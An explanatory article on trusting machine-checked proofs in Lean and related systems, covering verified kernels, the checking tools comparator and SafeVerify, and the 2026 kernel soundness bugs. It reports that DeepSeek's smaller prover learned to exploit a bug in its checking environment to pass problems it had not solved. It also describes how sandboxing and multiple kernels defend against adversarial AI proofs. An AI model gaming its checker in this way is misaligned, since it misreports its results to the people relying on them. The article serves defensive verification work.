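For Rocq, the MetaRocq project (called MetaCoq until Coq changed its name) has used Rocq itself to verify a type checker for a large part of Rocq's type theory. The proof assumes that every computation in that theory eventually finishes. This assumption implies that the theory is consistent, because any proof of a contradiction could then be reduced to a fully evaluated one, and the typing rules show that none exists. Rocq therefore cannot prove the assumption unless Rocq is inconsistent. Carneiro notes that the project also took for granted the check that recursive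 functions are well-behaved, a check that had caused soundness bugs in Coq. At the time of his 2024 paper, the verified checker could not yet process Coq's whole standard library.

For Lean4Lean, Carneiro instead wrote a complete checker first and then began proving it correct. His paper defines Lean's typing rules precisely and proves several basic properties, for instance that replacing a variable with a term of the right type preserves typing. Other properties are only conjectures, including that any two types of the same term are equal by Lean's rules of computation. The checker's correctness proof needs some form of this property.

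Carneiro claimed a proof of this property in his 2019 thesis but later found an error in one of the lemmas. He had assigned a level to each typing fact and assumed that combining facts of levels i and j gives a fact of level max(i, j), when it gives only i + j. The consistency result for the older version of Lean still holds because another argument avoids the lemma. That result doesn't directly cover Lean 4, whose type theory has additional features.

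Lean's type theory also contains computations that never finish, so Carneiro could not have adopted MetaRocq's assumption. His checker, Lean4Lean, stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, a limit high enough to check all of mathlib. It follows the C++ kernel closely, and most bugs he found in one also existed in the other. Proving Lean4Lean correct would therefore be good evidence, though not proof, that the C++ kernel is correct. Neither of the two kernels that checked the Fermat proof is verified.

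A system's proof of its own correctness is limited evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is correct. Such a proof is still useful, because people have to state exactly what the checker should do, and ordinary programming errors show up when the proof fails. Verifying the checker in a separate system gives better protection, since a false assurance would then require a mistake in that system as well.

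### Trusting a successor's proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that design their own successors. They imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action serves its goal. The agent considers building a more capable successor that follows the same policy. "Tiling" refers to the hope that this policy can repeat from one generation to the next, like identical tiles on a floor.

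Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b serves the goal". To conclude that b really does serve the goal, it needs

□(b serves the goal) → b serves the goal

for every action b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves this only for actions that it already proves acceptable. The agent would have to settle each action in advance, which defeats the purpose of a more capable successor.

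One workaround is to use theories of decreasing strength. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, T₂ is T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁. The chain ends at T₀, and each successor can prove less than the agent that approved it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss constructions that avoid this decline but regard none of them as a full solution.

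Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of the stronger-theory approach in HOL4, in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They assumed that a large cardinal exists, a set big enough to contain a model of HOL's logic. They built that model inside HOL4 and showed how to ensure that a statement φ means the same inside the model as outside it. If HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model and therefore outside it. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because HOL4 with the cardinal assumption is stronger than the logic it proves sound.

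To verify systems that can repeatedly replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and let a variable stand for the model that a statement refers to. This technique, which they call model polymorphism, relies on much stronger assumptions about sets than ordinary work in HOL4 does.

The obstacle arises only if the agent must approve all the successor's proofs in advance. If the successor must submit each proof to a fixed checker before acting, the system can endorse the proofs one at a time, as in the case of a particular number p. A faster checker could replace the fixed one, as Milawa replaces Level 1, once someone has proved that it accepts nothing the original would reject. The step from "a proof exists" to the conclusion would then be part of the agent's design, as it is in Milawa's kernel, and the designers would have to justify it from outside the agent's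 theory.

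## How should a proof from an AI system be checked?

A fixed checker protects people only if every proof has to pass through it. Lean's checker is its kernel, but most users never deal with it directly. They see marks in an editor or a build log, and a lot of other software lies between those and the kernel. How far a reader can rely on that software depends on where the proof came from.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes between honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes and use buggy tactics, but it has no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. The reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

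### Why AI output gets the stricter treatment

An honest author's mistake rarely falls in a gap in the checking, because it would do so only by chance. A learned prover is more likely to produce an error that falls in such a gap, because training steers it towards whatever gets its output accepted.

Keeping only the accepted attempts has a similar effect even after training has ended. In 2025, DeepSeek allowed its prover 1,024 attempts at each of the 657 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition, translated into Lean. That made 672,768 attempts in all. If a gap in the checker let it accept an invalid proof once in every 100,000 attempts, it would accept about seven. The prover solved fewer than a tenth of the problems, so most of the seven would be for problems it had not otherwise solved and would count as new solutions.

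Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, argues that subtle gaps are more worrying than crude ones. If a prover learned to switch off the kernel, it would soon do so everywhere, its training would collapse, and its developers would never release it. But a trick that works only occasionally can go unnoticed and remain in the released model.

### Four levels of checking

The manual describes four checks of increasing strength.

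| Check | Input | Establishes | Can miss | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks | the source file, open in an editor | the kernel accepted a proof from what the file and its imports declare | a "sorry" or a false axiom in an imported file | honest authors who checked their own libraries |
| Axiom report | one theorem and everything it cites | no "sorry" and no unexpected axioms | theorems that code added without the kernel | honest authors |
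| lean4checker | the compiled files that the build stored | the kernel accepts every stored declaration in a fresh process | a missing theorem, or symbols with a changed meaning | well-formed files and an uncompromised computer |
| comparator | a trusted statement file and the submitted proof | the theorem matches the trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes at least one kernel | a wrong statement | a safe sandbox and at least one correct checker |

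The Lean Language Reference considers the ticks sufficient for everyday work. It recommends running lean4checker automatically whenever a project changes, and reserves comparator for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI.

The axiom report is a convenience command, and it has had bugs. In 2025 Thomas Zhu, a Lean user, found that in version 4.19 it could list no axioms for a theorem whose proof was missing. Lean also printed an error, so a full build would have failed. Users disagreed about how serious the bug was. Some pointed out that the kernel had accepted nothing false. Zhu argued that people expect the report to be correct, and that earlier claims of correct formal proofs had usually relied on it.

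Running lean4checker as well does not solve this, because it has no statement to compare the theorem with. It would accept even a file containing no theorems. Rute gives a two-line example that makes the plus sign mean multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The file builds, lean4checker accepts it, the axiom report is clean, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Every step is valid, but the file proves that 1 times 0 is 0.

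A developer who uses the name GasStationManager had already written a tool for this problem, called *SafeVerify*. According to its documentation, the tool takes two compiled files, one containing the wanted statements with "sorry" in place of proofs and the other containing the submission. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that each wanted theorem appears in the submission with the same name and type, and that its proof uses only the three standard axioms. Definitions must be identical unless the first file left them open.

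SafeVerify doesn't replay the files that a submission imports, so, as Carneiro pointed out, a submission could import a second file full of unchecked material. That matters little for a website that accepts single files, but a large AI-generated project may have hundreds.

In *Checking large AI generated projects* (September 2025), Rute suggested using lean4checker to check every file and SafeVerify to check the final statement and its axioms. Carneiro confirmed that the separate replays can be combined safely, just as separately checked theorems can, as long as they cover every file down to a library that somebody has already checked.

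### One theorem through comparator

Comparator does the whole job in one program and also protects the computer. Suppose someone wants a proof that the square of an odd number is always one more than a multiple of 8. They write the statement file themselves:

```
-- Challenge.lean
import Mathlib
theorem odd_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry
```

An AI system returns a second file:

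```
-- Solution.lean
import Mathlib
theorem neighbours (k : ℕ) : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := ...
theorem odd_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := ...
```

The idea is that if n = 2k + 1, then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), and either k or k + 1 is even. The person who wants the proof doesn't need to know this. They only fill in a settings file:

```
{ "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
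  "theorem_names": ["odd_sq"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true }
```

The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the statement file in a sandbox and exports the result in a plain format.
2. It builds the submission in the same kind of sandbox. Any tactics the AI system wrote run here. They can read the computer's files, but apart from system devices they can write only to the project's build folder. Another sandboxed process exports the result.
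3. It compares the statement of `odd_sq` in the two exports, along with every declaration the statement depends on, such as the definitions of "odd", divisibility and subtraction.
4. It looks for axioms behind the submitted proof and rejects the submission if it finds one that isn't on the permitted list.
5. It replays the exported submission, including the lemma `neighbours`, through Lean's kernel and, with these settings, through nanoda as well.

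The third step would have failed if the submission had redefined the minus sign or had never added `odd_sq` to the table of accepted declarations. The extra lemma is harmless because the statement does not use it and the kernel checks its proof like any other.

Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator for Lean's developers, explained some of its design in an online discussion, *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). Lean's compiled files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking, so a deliberately corrupted file might take control of a program that loads it. Comparator never loads the submission's compiled files, so a malicious file could at worst take over the export process, which can only pass data on. The checking logic was then 176 lines of code, excluding the protective measures around it.

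Comparator matches statements literally, so it may reject a submission that expresses the same claim through different library definitions, even though Lean could prove the two versions equal. The author can usually fix this by restating the theorem, and accepting the wrong theorem would be a much worse error.

Keeping hostile code away from the kernel has already been useful. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug, fixed in July, that only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit, so it did not affect checks with comparator.

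### What comparator still takes for granted

According to the Lean Language Reference, five assumptions remain:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- Comparator itself works correctly.
- The submission cannot escape from the sandbox.
- No single bug affects all the checkers in use.
- The trusted file states what its author meant.

The sandbox in turn depends on the operating system and the hardware. Comparator's documentation includes a workaround for a known weakness that a later version of Linux will remove. It also warns users not to compile the submission before running the tool, because code that runs outside the sandbox could rewrite the statement file. Comparator would then compare the submission with the wrong statement.

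When a problem requires an answer as well as a proof, a person or another program also has to judge whether the answer is of the intended kind. *Comparator* gives the example of a file that poses the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, is true or false. The file leaves the answer blank and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. A submission could fill in the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The equivalence would then be trivial and the submission would pass every other check, but it wouldn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

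### Three bad proofs from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, with 439 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly school-level competition problems. The company's paper also included two PutnamBench proofs in an appendix. Lean users examined the material in a forum thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). On the second day, Wang Jingting noticed that the two proofs in the appendix didn't seem to prove anything. Others confirmed that both were incomplete and found a third bad proof among the 439.

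The first person to recheck all 439 files reported no problems. He had used a tool that relies on Lean's messages, and a developer of DeepSeek's previous prover said that prover's checking had relied on them too. The kernel had made no mistake, but the old version of Lean in use could finish without an error message even though the kernel had never accepted the theorem. Checking that the theorem was present caught this failure. SafeVerify rejected the bad miniF2F file because the theorem was missing, and accepted the other 438.

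Zhu at first thought the prover had found the gap by chance. He changed his mind when he saw that a smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, kept using an irrelevant piece of set theory that helped trigger it. He described this as "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

DeepSeek later revised its paper. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the smaller model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and reports that the main model, with 671 billion parameters, didn't do this. But the bad miniF2F file had disappeared from the release, and the main model's score in one category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17. This suggests that the main model had produced at least one proof that used the bug.

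The effect on DeepSeek's results was small. Its main score, 217 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test half, didn't change, because the bad proof was for a problem in the other half. Rute had asked George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, to check DeepSeek's submissions with the axiom report and lean4checker. Tsoukalas ran SafeVerify on all 49 claimed solutions, and all passed. While reading them, he found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems, so the total fell to 47. No automatic check in the table would have caught these errors, because the statements themselves were wrong.

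In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu later audited 635 published proofs. All 438 from DeepSeek used only the standard axioms, as did 186 of the 197 from another system, Kimina-Prover. The other eleven relied on native evaluation. The files released as miniF2F proofs from a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the problem statements, with "sorry" in place of the proofs. Nobody outside the project can use those files to check the system's reported score, though the score may still be correct.

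### Fast checks for training, slow ones for results

The best check is too slow for most training. In the discussion of comparator's design, Böving reported that checking a recent AI-assisted proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds on one processor core, with a prebuilt copy of mathlib. He guessed that a training loop would need an answer within a second. Expensive graphics processors sit idle until the results arrive. At 20 seconds each, checking all 672,768 PutnamBench attempts would take one core about 156 days, although attempts that fail to build don't need the full check.

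A checker can save time by treating the theorems of a trusted library as axioms instead of replaying their proofs. Böving was reluctant to add this to comparator because he wanted a result from the official tool to have a single clear meaning. Another participant asked that any fast version at least have a different name, so nobody would confuse it with the official one.

Axiom Math's online service offers both kinds of check. Its *verify_proof* tool relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly, which a creative adversary could exploit, according to the documentation. The company doesn't expect to change this, and directs people with untrusted code to slower tools that run proofs in isolation, such as its own *comparator*.

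Developers can use a fast check during training and also run a slower, stricter one from time to time. Rute recommends running the strict check every night or every week, because a proof that passes the fast check and fails the strict one reveals a bug or an exploit. Checking a sample finds common problems but can miss rare ones. If one accepted proof in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in 439 is bad, as in DeepSeek's release, the chance is about 50%. Developers should therefore run the strict check on every proof they publish or count towards a score.

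### Who uses comparator now

Lean's developers built comparator to support the AIMO competitions on Kaggle, which test AI systems on olympiad mathematics. In December 2025, Rute still described it as in beta at best. By August 2026, Anthropic was using it on the Fermat proof, and several benchmarks now require it.

*FormalQualBench*, from Math Inc., tests AI agents on theorems at the level of American doctoral qualifying exams. Under its instructions, all proofs should go through comparator and its sandbox. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark of harder theorems, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission. ByteDance's Seed Prover led its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* at the start of June 2026 with 45 problems solved, and Axiom Math's prover led by early September with 264. The benchmark accepts new problems, so the two totals may not refer to the same set.

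*AutoformBench* (2026) uses Lean Eval's software to prepare a separate workspace for each problem. The agent works in a disposable copy of that workspace, where it can read the trusted statements and the build settings. Only its proof file and an optional folder of lemmas count towards the grade, so editing the statement in its copy would not help the agent.

SafeVerify also remains in use, including on a site that pays bounties for proofs and for some entries on the PutnamBench leaderboard.

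All these benchmarks have a trusted statement before the AI system starts work. A research project often doesn't, because the system writes the statement and the proof together. Rute suggested extracting a statement file from the finished code automatically. Böving called this an easy trap, since comparator's guarantee depends on a trustworthy statement file and this one would come from the untrusted source. If the theorem is short enough, it is safer to follow Rute's other suggestion and have a person restate it independently, then require the AI system's result to prove that version. The Fermat project could do this easily because mathlib already contained the statement.

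## How often has the checker itself been wrong?

All the checks described above end with a kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs. Between late July and mid-September, Lean's developers closed at least eight ways to get a false theorem accepted, seven in the kernel and one in the software under it.

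### Logic, kernel and platform

A checker can accept a false theorem because its logic is inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had built arithmetic. Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory had a type of all types, which included itself, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that the theory was inconsistent. A bug-free kernel for such a logic would accept the contradiction, and so would any other kernel for the same logic.

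None of the eight Lean faults was of this kind. In seven, the logic was fine but the kernel enforced slightly different rules, as the toy kernel does without its comparison. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) calls the best known of them "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

The eighth fault was in Lean's runtime system, which manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts how many parts of a program still use each object, so it can reuse the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The kernel's code was correct, but the counter could overflow, and a carefully built proof could use the resulting memory corruption to get a false theorem accepted.

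Kernel faults like these are harder to notice than the string fault that Trail of Bits found, because the report on a theorem forged through one may list only the three standard axioms. Using the string fault added an extra axiom to the report.

### What survives a proof of False

Every theorem follows from False, so someone who can get a kernel to accept one proof of False can get it to accept any theorem by adding a line or two. Until the developers fix the bug, the kernel's acceptance of a theorem is no evidence for it if the author might be exploiting the bug.

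A bug in the kernel doesn't invalidate proofs that don't depend on the bug. In the toy kernel, the faulty `mp` no longer compares its two inputs, but `identity` still gives a valid proof of A → A because both of its calls to `mp` pass formulas that match. The forged proof of Q depends on a call in which the formulas don't match. If somebody restores the comparison and runs both programs again, `identity` returns the same theorem and the forgery fails.

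Replaying a real proof on a repaired kernel tests whether the proof relied on the fault. If the repaired kernel accepts the proof, the proof didn't need the fault. If it rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true, but somebody has to find out which step failed. The result covers only the faults repaired so far, so each newly discovered fault is a reason to replay the important proofs.

An author was unlikely to trigger the 2026 faults by accident. The July fault behind the Collatz "disproof" required a program to send a malformed declaration directly to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected it. According to the Lean Language Reference, the three faults repaired in version 4.34 also needed deliberately constructed input. These faults matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to a project that only processes its own source code.

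### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to search for proofs of False in several checkers. The search produced seven in Rocq and three across two of the alternative Lean kernels, but none in Lean's official kernel.

The official kernel had a clean record until July, when Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a fault that only code running in the kernel's own process could exploit. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference notes that such code already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

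Three days later, Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on reflection in HOL4, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

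Kumar's files contained no "sorry", and Lean's official kernel accepted them. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. But the disproof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The two kernels had failed for different reasons. The official kernel mishandled nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. It translates these types into simpler ones, and in doing so it could lose part of the declaration before checking it. Nanoda did check that part, but it didn't verify a type name in expressions that extract a field from a record. Kumar's proof was built so that the expression the official kernel failed to inspect was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

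Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda fault, and Bailey fixed it, about a week before the report on the official kernel. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that the two reports came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

Lean (2026) warned in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the fault in the official kernel could be exploited even through comparator. The malformed declaration survived the export, and the kernel that replayed it had the same fault. A current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof, so comparator users who had enabled nanoda needed to have it up to date.

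According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the disproof to publicize the launch of a company that relies on Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, which he helped write. The article reports that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. It also proposes a bet that within a year an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The Collatz case is weak evidence against the bet, because a refutation of a famous conjecture makes readers suspicious. A forged proof of something everybody already believed would attract much less attention.

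### August and September

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for mistakes with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and they found six more. Lean (2026) lists them in the notes for version 4.33.0 and classifies three as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of the six could have let an invalid proof past comparator, and nanoda caught them all. The same release added several checks that repair no known fault but make it harder to get an invalid proof past the kernel. On 21 August the developers released version 4.33.1 with further kernel and runtime fixes and encouraged users of older versions to upgrade (Lean, 2026).

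Selsam reported three more faults, which he had found using OpenAI's internal models, and the developers described the fixes in September. One fault came from how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. It grouped terms it had found equal and treated any two members of a group as equal. But the kernel's equality test can fail to recognise two equal terms, so the result of a comparison could depend on which comparisons had come before. An OpenAI agent given the description of this problem produced two different working exploits, so public bug reports help attackers as well as users, at least until everyone has upgraded.

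Another fault was in a test for whether a term is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the term, which switched off a protection elsewhere in the kernel. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, did not have this bug. The third fault was the overflowing counter in the runtime.

| Date and version | Fault | Who found it, and with what | Could it fool comparator? | Did another checker stop it? |
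|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in two alternative Lean kernels | Tristan Stérin, Claude Opus 4.6 | none found in Lean's official kernel | not applicable |
| 22 July, 4.32.1 | kernel: missing check on one kind of declaration | Patrick Hulin, GPT-5.6 Sol | no | not stated |
| 28 July, 4.32.2 | kernel: unchecked part of nested data types | Ramana Kumar, unnamed AI system; reported by Kiran Gopinathan | yes | current nanoda did; week-old nanoda and Lean4Lean did not |
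| 10 August, 4.33.0 | kernel: six mistakes, three of them certainly soundness bugs | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI cybersecurity system | one of the six | nanoda stopped all six |
| 14 September, 4.34.0 | kernel: equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI internal models | not stated | nanoda did |
| 14 September, 4.34.0 | kernel: faulty test for propositions | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI internal models | not stated | nanoda did not; Lean4Lean probably would have |
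| 14 September, 4.34.0 | runtime: overflowing counter | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI internal models | not stated | kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

The faulty test for propositions matters for the Fermat proof because a forged step that exploited it could have passed both kernels that checked the proof. There is no sign of such a step. Exploiting the fault takes specially constructed input, so Buzzard's search of the code makes a forged step less likely. The latest Lean version Anthropic mentioned was 4.33. Replaying the proof on a kernel from version 4.34 or later would be stronger evidence against such a step than a search.

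### How much does a second kernel add?

Reporters explaining why people can trust Lean usually mention its many kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the standard argument that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their faults are independent, the probability that both accept a given bad proof is

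0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Without independence, the second factor has to be the probability that the second kernel accepts a bad proof that has already fooled the first:

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

The 2026 record gives a rough idea of the second factor. Lean's developers have reported that the current nanoda was safe from nine of ten mistakes found in the official kernel or its runtime, and shared the other. The ten were the mistake behind the Collatz case, Selsam's first six and his last three. If one in ten is typical, both kernels would accept one in 10,000 bad proofs, compared with one in 1,000 for one kernel alone and one in a million if the kernels failed independently. People went looking for these ten mistakes, so they are not a random sample of bad proofs, and the estimate shows only that assuming independence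 is too optimistic.

One reason is that the kernels have no independent specification to follow. In January 2026 Breitner set up the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs rival kernels on the same exported proofs. Breitner (2026) also opened a discussion, *Lean Kernel Arena*, which soon turned to a test that nanoda failed. Nanoda accepted declarations labelled as theorems whose statements weren't propositions. Nobody could derive False from this, but the official kernel rejected them, and Breitner argued that the checkers should agree, since there was little to go by except the official kernel. Bailey added the check within half an hour. In February Breitner was still asking whether the specification was simply the official kernel, including its odd behaviour in unusual cases. Developers who treat one kernel as the standard may copy its mistakes.

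Some kernels share code or design as well as a specification. Lean4Lean had the Collatz fault because its treatment of data types is a port of the official kernel's. It also runs on Lean's runtime, so it offers less protection than nanoda against a fault there. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda that tries out a shortcut. By December the Arena had 36 checkers, but fewer separate designs, because its results table lists several checkers in two versions, such as kefir and kefir-wasm.

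Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote entirely in a new programming language. The page describes the kernel as sound by construction on whatever it accepts. Of 97 test files that a checker should reject, it rejected 84, declined 11 and got two wrong. Because the language is new, this kernel is unlikely to share a compiler bug with the others. But a model that learned from existing kernels may implement the same rule incorrectly in each kernel it writes.

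Using more kernels doesn't help if the fault is in something they all rely on. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, every correct kernel would accept a proof of a contradiction. The kernels also read the same exported file, so if the export program wrote out the wrong statement, they would all check that statement.

The calculation also changes when somebody is trying to deceive the checkers. An attacker doesn't submit bad proofs at random but searches for one that works. The relevant probability then concerns the kernels themselves: how likely is it that a determined search will find a usable fault in each one? If the answer is one in five per kernel, and the faults are unrelated, an attacker can fool two kernels with probability

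0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or one in 25, provided that one proof can exploit both faults. The Collatz "disproof" did exactly that. With five such kernels the probability falls to about one in 3,000, so extra kernels remain worthwhile, but nothing like one in a million follows from having two.

It is unclear how often anyone makes such an attempt. Breitner wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. As the previous section described, DeepSeek's smaller prover learned to exploit a fault in its checking environment during training. That fault was outside the kernel, but the same kind of training could reward a kernel exploit.

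De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs to pass. I think he is right, provided that users keep both programs up to date, a condition he also states. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow its updates daily.

Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. Copying a design normally makes a second kernel less useful, but con-ron is still a useful check because the design it copies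 has been proved consistent. The main remaining risk is a fault in a compiler or runtime, and the two kernels use different compilers and runtimes.

These kernels had a prominent test when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. He had produced the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that eight days before the verdict, Buzzard had listed the questions such a proof must answer, including whether it relied on a kernel bug. The Lean and mathlib communities ran the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers on an exported copy of the proof, isolated from any code in the source files. After about a day, they declared full confidence in the result.

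Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the groups' statement that con-leche and con-ron have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. That is slightly too strong, because con-leche's proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent and doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime. Even so, a false theorem would have passed only if one proof exploited faults in many differently built programs at once.

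### Is Lean's kernel too complicated?

Lean's developers and their critics draw different lessons from the same faults. De Moura thinks AI systems are effective at finding vulnerabilities, so the right response is to harden the official kernel, add other kernels and make rechecking easy. He rejected a proposal to keep malformed declarations from reaching the kernel by restricting the programs that users can run inside Lean. An attacker could still write the compiled files directly or alter memory, he argued, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations whatever their source.

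Critics ask why the kernel contains so much code. Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, raises this question in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic. He says he isn't gloating, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

Data types illustrate the critics' point. A Lean user declares the natural numbers, lists or trees by stating how to build their elements. The kernel checks the declaration, generates the corresponding induction principle and accepts it without further proof. In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel constructs the new type from simpler ones and proves the induction principle through the primitive rules, so a bug in that program makes the construction fail instead of producing a false theorem. Four of the twelve kernel changes listed for Lean 4.33.0, including the Collatz repair, concern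 data types declared in Lean's way. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached its kernel, but Lean 4 moved that translation into the kernel, where the Collatz fault later turned up.

The larger kernel does have advantages, above all the direct evaluation of functions that makes proofs by computation practical.

| System | Size of the checker | Reported faults |
|---|---|---|
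| Metamath | about 350 lines for one of the smallest checkers | several separately written checkers verify its main library |
| HOL Light | fewer than 500 lines | programs could once alter a constant's name after a proof |
| Lean 4 | about 20,000 lines for the official kernel, by van Doorn's guess | seven soundness faults repaired from July to September 2026 |
| Rocq | tens of thousands of lines | about one critical bug a year up to 2020; seven proofs of False in March 2026 |

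The sizes aren't fully comparable, because Metamath's users trust some things outside the kernel that Lean's users trust inside it. Metamath is a proof system whose only inference rule is substitution, and its users write the logic itself as axioms in the library. Its definitions are axioms too, and a separate program has to check that they are harmless. HOL Light's weakness came from OCaml, the language it runs in, which used to let programs change text in place. This weakness is a real instance of the editing attack on the toy kernel.

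The record does fit the critics' argument that less code means fewer faults. Seven faults in 20,000 lines is about one for every 2,900 lines. At that rate, HOL Light's 500-line kernel would have about a one in six chance of containing any faults, so its small size is enough to explain its good record.

The number of known faults in a checker depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but few people had a reason to attack it. Stérin's search in March found nothing in the official Lean 4 kernel, which on those results would have ranked far above Rocq. By September, newer models and more determined searches had found seven faults in it, at least some of which must have been there in March. A checker that hasn't been searched this thoroughly may look safer than it is.

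Nobody in this dispute is neutral. De Moura designed Lean, Paulson helped to create a rival system, and Kumar's company depends on a different kind of checker. Lean's developers have nevertheless accepted part of the criticism and begun what they call a Kernel Logic Renovation, which changes Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write.

Breitner describes the discoveries of 2026 as a "short spike". If the searches have already found most of the old mistakes, stronger models should find few new ones in the repaired kernel. But if the mistakes come mainly from the kernel's complexity, each new generation of models should find more.

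## What must a person still read?

Even a bug-free kernel certifies only the formal statement. A person still has to check that this statement expresses the intended claim. That takes far less reading than the proof would, but it is easy to get wrong, and no kernel will catch the mistake.

### A famous problem in three lines

A number is perfect if the divisors smaller than itself add up to it, as 1, 2 and 3 do for 6. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. This file appears to rule them out:

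```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n
def Helper (n : ℕ) : Prop := ...      -- used only inside the proof
theorem perfect_even (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) (h : IsPerfect n) : Even n := ...
```

The theorem reads as "every perfect number above 1 is even", and it has a correct proof. But mathlib's `divisors` includes the number itself. If n is above 1, its divisors include 1 and n, so they add up to at least n + 1 and `IsPerfect n` is false. The two hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and the theorem is vacuous, meaning that any conclusion would follow from them. The axiom report shows no problem because the contradiction is in the hypotheses.

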